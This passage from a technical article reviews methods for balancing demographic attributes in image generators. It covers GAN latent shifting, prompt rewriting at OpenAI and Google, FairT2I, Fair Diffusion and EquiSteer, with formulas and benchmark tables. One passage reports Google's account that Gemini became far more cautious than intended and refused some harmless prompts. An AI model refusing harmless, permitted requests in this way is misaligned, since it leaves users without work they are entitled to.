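In *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes*, Gerych, Hickey and colleagues (2023) ran latent distribution shifting on Progressive GAN with six racial groups as the target. The divergence fell only from 0.68 to 0.60. MaGNET, which *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes as sampling evenly from everything a generator can produce, without specifying any attribute, did slightly better at 0.56. The near-perfect scores on StyleGAN2 are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on other generators, or for attributes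 with more than two values.

#### Nearly independent attributes

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the age boundary is tilted, with the arrow (0.6, 0.8), and positive distances mean old. The code (1.2, 0.5) is at a distance of 0.6 · 1.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.12 from this boundary and produces an old man. The gender edit moves it to (−2, 0.5), at a distance of −0.8, which produces a young woman. The edit changes age as well as gender because the two arrows are not at right angles, a problem called entanglement. Shen and colleagues correct for this by removing from the gender arrow the part that points along the age arrow. The corrected arrow is (0.8, −0.6). Moving the original code four units against it gives (−2, 2.9), which produces a woman whose distance from the age boundary is still 1.12.

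Boundaries tilt partly because the samples used to find them are skewed. In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) found that Progressive GAN's faces with eyeglasses were mostly older men and those without, mostly young women. Moving codes towards eyeglasses raised the eyeglasses score by 0.39 and the male score by 0.34. When they found the direction from a sample balanced across four attributes, the changes were 0.32 and 0.07.

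Tan and colleagues don't make this correction because they found that their arrows were almost at right angles to each other. Doubinsky and colleagues' results support this for StyleGAN's second list of numbers, where balancing at full resolution helped little. However, right angles don't guarantee that changing one trait leaves the others alone, and Shen and colleagues still saw eyeglasses appear when they made faces look older.

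#### A manageable number of groups

With m yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵐ subgroups, and each needs its own edited codes, filter and mixture. Three attributes give 8 subgroups and 20,000 edited codes. Ten attributes give 1,024 subgroups and about 2.6 million codes, and the generator has to turn each code into an image before the classifier can check it. Some combinations are also so rare that the classifier has few examples to learn from.

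This scheme suits race badly because Tan and colleagues treat "Black", "Asian" and "White" as separate yes-or-no attributes. Balancing "Black" makes half of all faces Black but sets no target for the racial mix of the other half. Balancing "Black" and "Asian" together would require a quarter of the faces to count as both. A single attribute with several values would avoid both problems, but it would need a different way of drawing the boundaries.

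### Variety and image quality

Tan and colleagues judged variety and quality by eye and reported both as high, but gave no FID or diversity score. There are two reasons to expect some loss of variety. First, the edit puts every code in a group at the same distance from the boundary, so faces that are only slightly masculine or just past middle age become rarer, and the filter removes more of them. Second, each of the ten clouds in a mixture is fitted to at most about 250 codes, too few to determine how 512 numbers vary together.

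Maragkoudakis and colleagues addressed the same problem with simpler methods. One method takes two codes from an under-represented group and generates faces from points on the line between them. This lowered the ratio of the most common age group to the rarest from 21.3 to 11.4, though they note that the new faces resemble the existing ones. Drawing new codes from a small region around a single face's code gave more varied images but lowered the ratio only to 16.7.

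Better balance could also lower measured quality. In their images, the faces with the highest automated quality scores were mostly white adult men, and those with the lowest were mostly children of colour. StyleGAN2 may draw under-represented groups less well, the score may be biased towards the majority, or both.

Truncation, a common way of improving image quality, makes the output less balanced. It pulls every code towards the average code, which removes odd-looking faces. Maluleke and colleagues found that annotators preferred heavily truncated images to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time, but heavy truncation reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to zero. Applying truncation after balancing the codes may undo part of the correction.

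*FairStyle* edits the generator itself. StyleGAN2 turns each latent code into several thousand style channels, numbers that control details of the image. Karakas and colleagues search for the channel that most affects an attribute and add a constant to it for every image, adjusting the constant until the groups are even. This takes about two minutes for one attribute. For age and eyeglasses, the method gave a divergence of 0.0157, half of what they measured for latent distribution shifting. FID rose only from 14.11 to 14.72, and some rise is expected because the corrected images no longer share the skew of the real photographs. They did not compute FID for latent distribution shifting, so the two methods can't be compared on image quality.

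Latent distribution shifting lets users request a particular subgroup. Tan and colleagues used this to test Face++, a commercial face classifier, which misjudged the gender of 4.19% of the generated women and 0.81% of the men. Since the labels came from the sampler, some of these errors may have occurred because the generator produced a face that didn't match its label.

### Why it does not carry over to text-to-image diffusion

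Gerych and colleagues tried editing with linear boundaries on a diffusion model that generates celebrity faces without a prompt. They used a sampler that adds no fresh noise. With three age groups as the target, editing raised the divergence from 0.411 to 0.525. Their method, which trains a small network to turn ordinary noise into balanced noise, lowered it to 0.130. The starting noise evidently influences age in a way that linear boundaries don't capture.

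Pal and colleagues instead fitted Gaussian mixtures to a diffusion model's half-denoised images. They labeled the clusters as age, gender or race by assuming that age differences are the largest and race differences the smallest, which is fragile. Their models also generate only faces and don't accept prompts.

One boundary works for every StyleGAN2 image because the code alone determines the face. A text-to-image model also uses a prompt, and the same starting noise can produce a woman for "nurse" and a man for "firefighter". A boundary found for one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next, so a user would have to generate, classify and sort thousands of images again for each new prompt.

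## Rewriting the prompt: DALL·E 2, Gemini and factual accuracy

The simplest way to get an image of a woman firefighter from a text-to-image model is to ask for one. A service can do this for the user. When a prompt doesn't specify an attribute such as gender, a program draws a value at random from the target distribution and adds the matching word before passing the prompt to the generator. Unlike latent distribution shifting, this requires no boundary or classifier for each new prompt.

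Suppose a user asks for "a photo of a firefighter". The target is half women and half men, with 30% young, 50% middle-aged and 20% elderly people. For each image, the program draws one random number between 0 and 1 for gender and another for age. For gender, a number below 0.5 means "woman". For age, a number below 0.3 means "young", one from 0.3 to 0.8 means "middle-aged", and anything higher means "elderly". If the numbers are 0.31 and 0.86, the generator receives "a photo of an elderly woman firefighter".

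Over many images, how closely the group shares match the target depends on how reliably the generator depicts the added words. If "woman" and "man" are each added to half the prompts, and the generator shows a woman for 96% of the "woman" prompts and 2% of the "man" prompts, the share of women is 0.5 · 0.96 + 0.5 · 0.02 = 49%. Small sets can still be unbalanced, since four independent draws give four people of the same gender one time in eight. A service that always returns four images can avoid this by assigning two to each gender.

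A cruder version adds only a general request to the prompt, such as "from diverse racial groups". This takes even less work, but it sets no target, so nobody knows in advance what share of the images each group will make up.

### DALL·E 2 and Gemini

OpenAI announced a change of this kind to its generator DALL·E 2 on July 18, 2022, as the news site ForkLog reported. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company wrote that the technique applies "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

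That result is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since an increase from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. It also measures whether users noticed diversity, not how closely the group shares matched the world's population.

OpenAI did not explain the technique in its announcement. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, some of the new images included text that nobody had asked for. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporter that coherent text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt. This suggests, but does not prove, that the system was adding words to prompts.

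Google's attempt to diversify its images failed publicly. In February 2024, it added image generation to Gemini, its conversational app, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, and Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* lists examples such as Native Americans in Viking dress and Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people as Nazi soldiers.

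The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures but had overlooked prompts for which variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan still defended the original aim. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

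Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and did not mention rewritten prompts, so Gemini may have added words to prompts, used altered weights, or both. Whichever it did, a prompt rewriter can have the first fault. The rule that OpenAI described in 2022 applies when a prompt specifies no race or gender. "A Viking chieftain in the year 900" does not name a race, but the setting implies one. The system therefore has to account for what a prompt implies as well as check for missing words.

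It is less clear what the two companies' products do to prompts now. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the successor to its DALL·E series is part of a language model, GPT-4o, and can draw on that model's knowledge. The AI vendor OwnYourAI, summarising OpenAI's comparison with DALL·E 3, reports more varied output in every category but some remaining skew. For a later product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes classifiers that check the request, any uploaded image and the finished picture. These classifiers block forbidden content and do not balance groups.

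In Balestri's 2026 audit, neither OpenAI's nor Google's image generator can have been set to show men and women equally often for the prompt "a human being". A generator that did so would nearly always produce between 45% and 55% men in 400 images. Both fell far outside that range, with OpenAI's producing almost only men and Google's mostly women. The audit's software also labelled nearly all the people white, a far higher share than in the world's population. These results apply only to the way Balestri accessed the models, since an app built on either one could add its own wording to the prompt.

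### What diversity instructions do to history

Gemini's failure raised the question of how often diversity instructions make historical pictures wrong. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure this. They constructed it in four steps:

1. They asked GPT-4o for famous events in a given period and culture in which most participants belonged to a given race or gender, and for three kinds of participant in each event.
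2. A program searched Wikipedia for passages about who those participants were.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded which group was dominant and which groups took part at all.
4. After cleaning and rebalancing, 756 entries remained, 600 about race and 156 about gender.

Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. Labels for the dominant gender were the least accurate, at 88%. Errors of this size matter for the absolute scores but less for comparisons between two prompts, because the same labels apply to both.

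For each entry, the generator had to show the faces of representative participants. FairFace then sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. Suppose the participants were all white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture wrongly includes two groups but correctly includes or omits the other five, so its *involved demographic accuracy* is 5/7, or 71%. The two extra groups give it a *factual diversity divergence* of 2/7, or 29%. A third score applies the same accuracy calculation to the dominant group, and a fourth, an F1 score, accounts for both wrongly included and wrongly omitted groups.

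These scores make errors look small. If history and the picture each have one dominant race and the two differ, the picture is still scored as right on five of the seven racial groups, or about 71%. Under either diversity instruction, DALL·E 3's score for the dominant race fell from 77.4% to about 72%, just above that level.

One of the two instructions was to show people "from diverse racial groups" or "gender groups". The other, from an older method called ENTIGEN, was to draw as if anyone could have the role, whatever their gender or skin colour. The table gives DALL·E 3's results, in percentages, with the ENTIGEN wording and then with three attempted fixes. "Accuracy" is the score for the groups involved, and "excess" is the diversity divergence, for which zero is best.

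| Prompt | Race: accuracy | Race: excess | Gender: accuracy | Gender: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.90 | 18.98 | 78.36 | 5.22 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.39 | 31.01 | 69.72 | 21.13 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 62.92 | 23.51 | 71.83 | 22.62 |
| + recalled facts | 60.89 | 26.28 | 78.08 | 10.38 |
| + retrieved facts | 69.46 | 14.40 | 79.25 | 0.94 |

The instruction lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on race and 8.6 on gender. Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy on race fell less, by 2.9 points with this wording and 5.1 with the other. Without any instruction, DALL·E 3 showed about 1.3 too many racial groups per picture, and the instruction raised this to about 2.2. The 1.3 figure may not reflect the generator alone, because OpenAI's interface seems to have been rewriting prompts already. In a developer-forum thread from January 2024, linked from vasyl's *AI Bias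 and Safety* (2024), a user asks why DALL·E 3's rewriting focuses so much on ethnicity.

Wan and colleagues summarise the damage as a 181.66% increase in divergence, which makes it seem much worse than their table does. The fall of eight or nine points in accuracy is a better guide. The 181.66% figure is the average of four relative changes for DALL·E 3. The two for race are 50% and 63%, while the two for gender exceed 300% because the starting value was only 5.22. One of the gender results is also doubtful, since all four of its scores are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, probably because of a copying error.

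The instructions made the pictures more racially diverse for 54.7% of the entries, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases. In the remaining third or so, accuracy did not fall because the extra groups either belonged in the picture or replaced other errors.

### Looking up the facts first

The repairs in the table put a language model between the user and the generator. Telling the language model to think step by step helped with race but hardly with gender. In some cases, its reasoning correctly identified the participants as all men but still included a plan for adding women, because the diversity instruction remained.

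The other two repairs, which Wan and colleagues call fact-augmented intervention, have the model output the historical composition first. In one version, the model generates this information from its training. In the other, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and the model turns them into instructions for the picture. With retrieved facts and the ENTIGEN wording, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than without any diversity instruction. With retrieved facts and the other wording, its accuracy was above that baseline for race (68.55%) but slightly below it for gender (77.50%).

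There are two reasons to discount the success of retrieval somewhat. First, the correction finds its Wikipedia passages with the same kind of queries that produced the benchmark's labels. If an article is wrong or incomplete, the correction and the label can share the mistake, and the benchmark will count the mistake as accurate. Second, the divergence is an average in which pictures with too many groups offset pictures with too few. The gender value of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that nearly every picture was right, and at 79.25% accuracy, many weren't.

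All 756 prompts concern historical events. A correction that made every "firefighter" match the historical record would do well on this benchmark, even though it would defeat the purpose of the diversity instruction. The benchmark would also need ordinary prompts to show that a system can tell them apart from historical ones.

The method also needs a generator that can follow long prompts. Stable Diffusion 2 failed to produce meaningful pictures from the extended prompts, so Wan and colleagues tested the repairs only on DALL·E 3. Gemini was unavailable because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

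### FairT2I: finding the open attributes

The rewriter in the firefighter example uses a fixed list of attributes. *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) introduces FairT2I, a method in which a language model writes a new list for each prompt. A journal version followed, *FairT2I* (Sakurai, Koyama and Sato, 2026).

For the prompt "a headshot of a psychologist", the language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) listed attributes the prompt left open and possible values for each, including three genders, six racial groups and three age ranges, as well as options for clothing, glasses, facial hair, expression and setting. The program draws one value per attribute from the target distribution. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, works these values into a natural sentence, which goes to the generator in place of the original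 prompt.

The mathematics behind this is a mixture. Let y be the prompt, x an image and a the value of an open attribute. The probability of getting image x is the probability of each value multiplied by the probability of x given that value, added up over all values:

p(x | y) = Σₐ p(a | y) · p(x | a, y)

The first factor, p(a | y), holds the skew. For "firefighter" it might be 0.97 for men and 0.03 for women. FairT2I replaces it with the target T(a | y) and leaves the second factor alone:

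p_new(x | y) = Σₐ T(a | y) · p(x | a, y)

With T at 0.5 for each gender, women firefighters appear far more often but look the same as before. If the generator tends to give women a stereotyped pose, it will still do so, and more viewers will see it.

Sakurai and Sato state the formula for the *score*, the direction in which a noisy picture has to change to become more probable. This is what a diffusion network's noise prediction amounts to, apart from sign and scale. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of the first equation gives

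∇ log p(x | y) = Σₐ p(a | x, y) · ∇ log p(x | a, y)

The weights are p(a | x, y), the probability of each attribute value given the half-formed picture and the prompt. Once the picture clearly shows a man, the weight on "man" is almost 1. Sakurai and Sato use p(a | y) instead, which ignores the picture. They derive this by assuming that the image and attribute are independent given the prompt, but then choosing an attribute would not affect the image. With fixed weights of one half, the sampler would push every picture towards both genders at every step and could produce a blend.

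The method used in practice doesn't depend on this assumption, although the theory offered for it does. The method draws one value and uses it for the whole image, which samples the mixture p_new exactly as long as the rewritten prompt yields the same images as p(x | a, y).

### How well FairT2I meets its targets

In their main tests, Sakurai and Sato used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 200 headshots per occupation and scored the images by FD. Across 50 occupations, with equal shares as the target, their method lowered FD for gender from 0.2056 to 0.0123. Adding the ENTIGEN phrase lowered it to 0.0661. With Fair Diffusion, which adds its instruction during denoising, FD was 0.2083.

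The 0.0123 is too low to be an ordinary average over occupations, since even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.04 on 200 images by chance. Sakurai and Sato probably pooled the 50 occupations, which makes the unmodified generator look better than it is. FairT2I draws afresh for every image in every occupation, so its advantage over the unmodified generator may be larger than these scores indicate.

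Race improved less, from 0.3907 to 0.1864, which is only slightly better than ENTIGEN's 0.2001. The language model did not list Indian or Southeast Asian as racial groups, while the target, based on FairFace's categories, included both. A generator that split its images evenly among the other five groups would have an FD of 0.24, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the two missing groups. Sakurai and Sato suggest giving the model examples that include them. Most of the 25 people they asked also left these groups out; three included Indian as a race and none mentioned Southeast Asian.

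In a second test the target was US employment statistics for five occupations. The table gives the FD for each.

| Occupation | Gender: original | Gender: FairT2I | Race: original | Race: FairT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.3637 | 0.0710 | 0.6050 | 0.0677 |
| Computer programmer | 0.1651 | 0.0170 | 0.2213 | 0.0885 |
| Doctor | 0.3843 | 0.0550 | 0.2110 | 0.1137 |
| Nurse | 0.1796 | 0.0537 | 0.1971 | 0.1541 |
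| Housekeeper | 0.1459 | 0.0121 | 1.0207 | 0.2001 |

For CEOs, the gender shares went from about 26 percentage points off the target to 5. The scores for programmers and housekeepers are as low as can be measured with 200 images, so the difference between the two is not meaningful. Fair Diffusion came closer to the target on race for doctors (0.0750) and nurses (0.1285).

The ENTIGEN phrase did badly here because it doesn't specify a particular distribution. It raised the racial FD for programmers from 0.2213 to 0.6115 and more than doubled it for doctors and nurses. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which general requests for diversity overshot and produced a bias against the group that had been over-represented.

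FairT2I can also vary things other than people. For a prompt about an aeroplane flying into a monster-shaped cloud, the language model listed types of aircraft, times of day and artistic styles. On 50 general prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a measure of the spread between images rose from 11.66 with ordinary guidance at a scale of 7 to 19.18 with FairT2I. The score for matching the prompt fell from 29.84 to 28.35. Some of that loss may come from the longer prompts, which text encoders do not always follow completely.

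### The dispute over the target

FairT2I can target any distribution, so someone has to choose one. Equal shares avoid carrying past exclusion into new pictures. As Sakurai and Sato point out, occupational statistics reflect unequal access to education and discrimination at work, and a picture of "a pilot" needn't reproduce either. Equal shares also make it more likely that people see underrepresented groups. A set of four pictures of pilots includes no women 6% of the time with an even split, compared with 69% of the time at the US workforce share of 9%.

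But what counts as an even split depends on the categories used. FairFace has separate categories for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, so an even split gives them three sevenths of the images, or 43%. The list for the psychologist had a single category, "Asian", among six, which would get 17%. This problem is small with two genders, but the choice of racial categories can determine the result, and the goal of an even split doesn't determine which categories to use.

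Real-world shares are less arbitrary because anyone can check them against a published count. They also correct generators that exaggerate real disparities. In their survey of bias research, Wan and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of the "inmates" in Stable Diffusion's images had dark skin, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. Equal shares would introduce a different error by making half of the pictured prisoners women, when most real prisoners are men.

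This target depends on place and time. A user in Lagos has no particular reason to want American workforce figures, and this year's figures will be wrong in twenty years. Another complication is that OpenAI's 2022 aim referred to the world's population, which is about half female, rather than the world's firefighters, who are mostly men. A company can call either target realistic, but the two produce very different pictures.

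For prompts about particular historical events, accuracy should take priority over diversity. A picture of the American Founding Fathers as a racially mixed group misinforms people about who held power, and it hides the exclusion that diversity advocates want people to notice. However, the historical record is often incomplete, especially about people whom writers of the time ignored, and a system that relies on Wikipedia will repeat those gaps. It can also be unclear how much accuracy a user wants, since someone who asks for "an office in the 1950s" may want historically accurate people or only period furniture. A theatre director who wants a picture of a racially mixed cast playing the Founding Fathers should still be able to get one.

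That last case favours leaving the choice to the user, who knows what the picture is for. Sakurai and Sato built an interface in which people can see and edit the detected attributes, but don't yet know how people would use it. They also warn that someone could set an extremely skewed target to produce hateful images. But many users will probably never open such an interface, so the company's default will determine what they see.

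These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different prompts. A sensible rewriter would follow the prompt's explicit words first, then facts that the setting implies, and choose at random only what is still unspecified. Google's 2024 statement is consistent with this order. The remaining disagreement is about the default for open prompts such as "a pilot". For gender, equal shares are a reasonable default, because they are easy to define and a small set of images will usually show both women and men. No default for race is as easy to defend, and a company that picks one should at least publish its categories and shares.

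## Adding a fairness instruction while the image forms: Fair Diffusion

Adding a word to the prompt often changes the whole picture, even when the starting noise stays the same. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighter's portrait in which adding "female" to the prompt changed the composition without clearly changing the person's apparent gender. The paper's method, Fair Diffusion, leaves the user's prompt unchanged and adds a separate instruction during denoising, so the picture stays much the same but shows a different person.

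It works in three steps:

1. A program checks the prompt against a lookup table of biased concepts, such as "firefighter". Each entry holds instructions, for example the pair "female person" and "male person".
2. The program draws at random, with the odds set by the target distribution, which of the two descriptions to promote.
3. During denoising, it pushes the picture towards the chosen description and away from the other one.

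Any user can fill in the table. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) add in the journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, that a company could build the table into a deployed service.

### The modified noise estimate

The push in step 3 is semantic guidance, a technique from Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*. It adds one term, γ, to the formula for classifier-free guidance:

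ε̄ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅)] + γ

Everything before γ is the ordinary prediction for prompt y at guidance scale w. To find γ, the program runs the denoising network once more with the description e, say "female person", in place of the prompt, and subtracts the prediction without any prompt:

ψ = ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, ∅)

ψ is the change that the description would make to the noise estimate. The program reverses the sign of ψ to push the image away from a description.

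Used whole, ψ would bring in everything the network associates with "female person", which may include a different background. The program therefore keeps only the largest values of ψ, positive or negative, and multiplies them by an edit scale s:

γ = s · ψ where |ψ| reaches a chosen percentile, and γ = 0 everywhere else

Suppose ψ had five values, (0.1, −0.8, 0.05, 0.6, −0.2), and the program kept the two largest in absolute value. With s = 5, γ would be (0, −4, 0, 3, 0), leaving three of the five values in the noise estimate unchanged. Brack and colleagues found that changing 1 to 5% of the values is enough to make the wanted change to the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a 512 × 512 pixel picture with 16,384 numbers, so γ changes roughly 160 to 820 of them at each step.

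Delaying the edit also protects the rest of the picture. For the first δ steps γ is zero, so the prompt alone determines the layout. A longer delay preserves more of the original but weakens the edit. An example in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* delays the edit by 10 steps, uses edit scales from 4 to 5.4, and keeps between 1 and 7.5% of the values, depending on the concept.

Two further details complete the method. The program can add momentum, a running average ν of earlier pushes, which speeds up changes that keep going in the same direction:

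γₜ = s · (masked ψ) + m · νₜ, with νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

The average builds up during the delay, but the program applies nothing until the delay ends. When there are several descriptions, the program computes a γ for each and adds them, optionally weighted. Fair Diffusion uses two descriptions, so the network makes four predictions per step instead of the two needed for ordinary guidance.

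Brack and colleagues relate the formula to classifier guidance but note that this doesn't guarantee success, because the network's predictions are not really the gradients of a classifier. The mask limits what the push changes directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same. At the next step the network processes the whole picture again, and a changed face can affect its predictions for the hair, clothes and background.

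### The test on 150 occupations

Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "A photo of the face of a", followed by one of about 150 occupations. They generated 250 pictures per occupation without the instruction and 250 with it, from the same starting noise, and used FairFace to count the men and women.

Friedrich and colleagues also compared the output with the training data. Stable Diffusion learned from part of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. They used CLIP to search the collection for images that matched their prompts, and found 1.83 million pictures of people in these occupations. The generator amplified the skew in these pictures for 56% of occupations, reproduced it to within 4 percentage points for 22%, and reduced it for 22%. Teachers, for example, were almost evenly split in the training images but not in the output.

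This evidence of amplification is rough because the training images counted were selected with CLIP, which has its own gender associations. The margin of error for 250 pictures is also up to 6 points, so chance alone could move an occupation from one category to another.

Friedrich and colleagues evaluated the correction separately on 64 occupations that leaned female and 86 that leaned male, so that opposite skews wouldn't cancel out. The unmodified generator's median share of women was well outside 50% ± 4 in both groups. Fair Diffusion moved both medians inside that range.

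A median is a poor guide to any single occupation, and Friedrich and colleagues note that the results still varied. Some of this variation is unavoidable. With 250 pictures per occupation, about one in five occupations would fall outside the band by chance even if the true share were exactly half for all of them.

One clear failure was "dishwasher". Stable Diffusion mostly drew the machine, and the matching images in LAION-5B mostly showed it too, so there was usually no face for the instruction to change. The instruction's wording also affected the results. Pushing towards "female person" worked less well without also pushing away from "male person", and "female gender" worked less well than "female person". For couples, the instruction "homosexual" mostly produced two men.

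Instructions that mentioned non-binary people were also less reliable. When Friedrich and colleagues added "non-binary person" to the descriptions to push away from, while still pushing towards a man or a woman, the shares of men and women ended up further from equal. They suspect that Stable Diffusion learned little about the term. The test doesn't show how well the method would produce non-binary people, because the instructions never pushed towards that description and FairFace has no category for them.

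### Later tests found smaller gains

Three later groups ran Fair Diffusion on the same generator, and only one found that it made much difference to gender balance. In *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), the average distance from an even gender split over eight occupations fell from 40 percentage points to 17. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports a slight worsening over six occupations, from 0.73 to 0.79 on an imbalance score where zero is best. In the test mentioned earlier, Sakurai and Sato found practically no change.

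The settings may explain much of the disagreement. Friedrich and colleagues chose fairly weak settings to preserve the pictures, and say that stronger ones enforce the instruction better but change the pictures more. The three groups also worded their prompts differently. Anyone who adopts the method therefore has to tune it on their own prompts and can't predict their results from the original one.

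The push can also work better in one direction than the other. In the test by Gaintseva and colleagues, Fair Diffusion raised the share of men among nurses from 0.7% to only 16.2%. The coin comes up "male" half the time, so at most about a third of the pushes toward men can have produced one. Among pilots, Fair Diffusion raised the share of women from 15% to 74%, well past the target.

### The list, the coin and the side effects

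Someone has to know in advance which prompts are biased and enter them in the table. Occupations are an obvious start, but Girrbach and colleagues also found strong skews for activities such as mowing and baby care, and nobody can list every activity. A simple table can also produce false matches. An entry for "nurse" also matches "a male nurse", and the coin flip will push half of those pictures towards women. Friedrich and colleagues hope that software will eventually detect unfair prompts.

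Friedrich and colleagues' coin flip also didn't depend on the gender shown in the uncorrected image, so the instruction contradicted that gender about half the time. If a generator draws 90% men, only 40% of the pictures have to change to reach an even split. If its output is already even, none have to change, but the instructions would still call for changing half of them, and each unnecessary change risks spoiling a good picture.

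The third objection is that the edits are entangled with other content. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, measured this for a related method, DECODI, on Stable Diffusion XL. DECODI has no coin and no opposite description. It pushes every picture away from one biased concept, and its formula does not include a mask:

ε̄ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅) − γ]

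Two people labelled 600 pictures made with the method and 600 made without it. The table gives their combined labels, and its second column lists the attribute each instruction was meant to correct.

| Occupation | Attribute to correct | Before and after | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | female | 99.5% → 13.0% | elderly 2.0% → 33.5%; Black 17.3% → 42.3% |
| CEO | elderly | 55.8% → 0.5% | white 94.0% → 52.8% |
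| Firefighter | white | 88.5% → 11.3% | young 68.5% → 26.5% |

All three corrections overshot. The CEOs, for example, went from mostly elderly to 87.5% young. A strong enough push in one direction will have this effect, and choosing the direction at random for each image would have avoided it. 96.5% of the CEOs were still men because the instruction did not address gender.

Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the side effects come from entanglement inside the generator. The wording of the instructions probably contributed too. GPT-4o wrote them as long lists, and the list for nurses included "young female", "apron" and "long hair", so steering away from it would be expected to produce older nurses. The results for firefighters are better evidence of entanglement, because their list described only white people's features and did not mention age.

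Kupssinskü and colleagues think that some of the corrected faces had mixed racial features. The two annotators agreed on race for 96% of the original firefighters but only 74% of the corrected ones. The age figures for the original CEOs are even less reliable, because the annotators agreed on age only half the time.

### EquiSteer: detect, erase, insert

Two methods from 2026 address parts of these objections. EquiSteer intervenes in the generator's cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt's words is added to each patch of the unfinished picture. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every patch. Gaintseva and colleagues first run pairs of prompts through the generator, one with an attribute such as "male" and one without. They then use the differences in activations to compute a steering vector s, which points in the "male" direction, for each layer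 and denoising step.

During generation, a gate first checks whether the prompt already names an attribute. It compares the activations aₖ of each patch k with the steering vector and takes the strongest match:

d = maxₖ (aₖ · s)

The threshold lies halfway between the average d for prompts that name the attribute and the average for neutral ones. The program makes this check once per attribute value, in one layer at the first step. If d is above the threshold for "male" or for "female", it generates the picture normally. Otherwise it draws a target at random and changes the activations in every cross-attention layer:

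a′ = (I − UUᵀ) a + α · s

Here I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the attribute directions. The first term removes the activations' components along those directions. The second term adds the drawn attribute with strength α, which is the average d for prompts that name that attribute.

Suppose a patch had only three activations, the first for "male", the second for "female" and the third for everything else. A "CEO" prompt gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). Erasing the two gender activations leaves (0, 0, 0.4), and inserting "female" with α = 0.8 gives (0, 0.8, 0.4). Without erasing, the result would be (0.9, 1.0, 0.4), which could produce a face with both male and female features.

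The table gives the percentage of women among 1,000 pictures per occupation from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Occupation | Unmodified | Fair Diffusion | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 3.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Doctor | 8.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Pilot | 15.0 | 73.9 | 41.6 |
| Technician | 0.7 | 55.3 | 37.5 |
| Fashion designer | 92.2 | 66.7 | 49.6 |
| Librarian | 80.6 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 79.5 | 57.9 |
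| Nurse | 99.3 | 83.8 | 56.8 |

EquiSteer's average distance from an even split was 5.1 points, compared with 16.7 for Fair Diffusion, although Fair Diffusion did better on technicians. On newer generators, the distance fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points for Stable Diffusion XL and from 47.3 to 9.7 for SANA.

Gaintseva and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Inserting the attribute without erasing or gating left an average distance of 16.5 points, about the same as Fair Diffusion. Adding erasing lowered the distance to 9.5 but worsened the results for prompts that named a gender, and only about 73% of the pictures for prompts such as "a male doctor" showed men. Adding the gate raised that share to 99.5%. It also lowered the distance for neutral prompts from 9.5 to 5.1, which is odd because a perfect gate would never act on them.

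These tests used CLIP to count the men and women, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP to process its prompts, so the scores could be too favourable. Gaintseva and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o, after comparing its labels with those of two people on 600 pictures. The improvements were as large or larger when measured with GPT-4o's labels.

With the gate, EquiSteer treats every neutral prompt alike, so it doesn't need a list of biased occupations. Someone still has to choose the attributes and their values and compute the vectors. EquiSteer sets the gate's threshold using prompts that state an attribute outright, so the gate may well miss an attribute that the setting only implies, as in "a Viking chieftain", which could repeat Gemini's mistake. EquiSteer also draws its target without checking what the image would have shown anyway, so it makes as many unnecessary changes as Fair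 Diffusion.

### Re-optimising the text embedding
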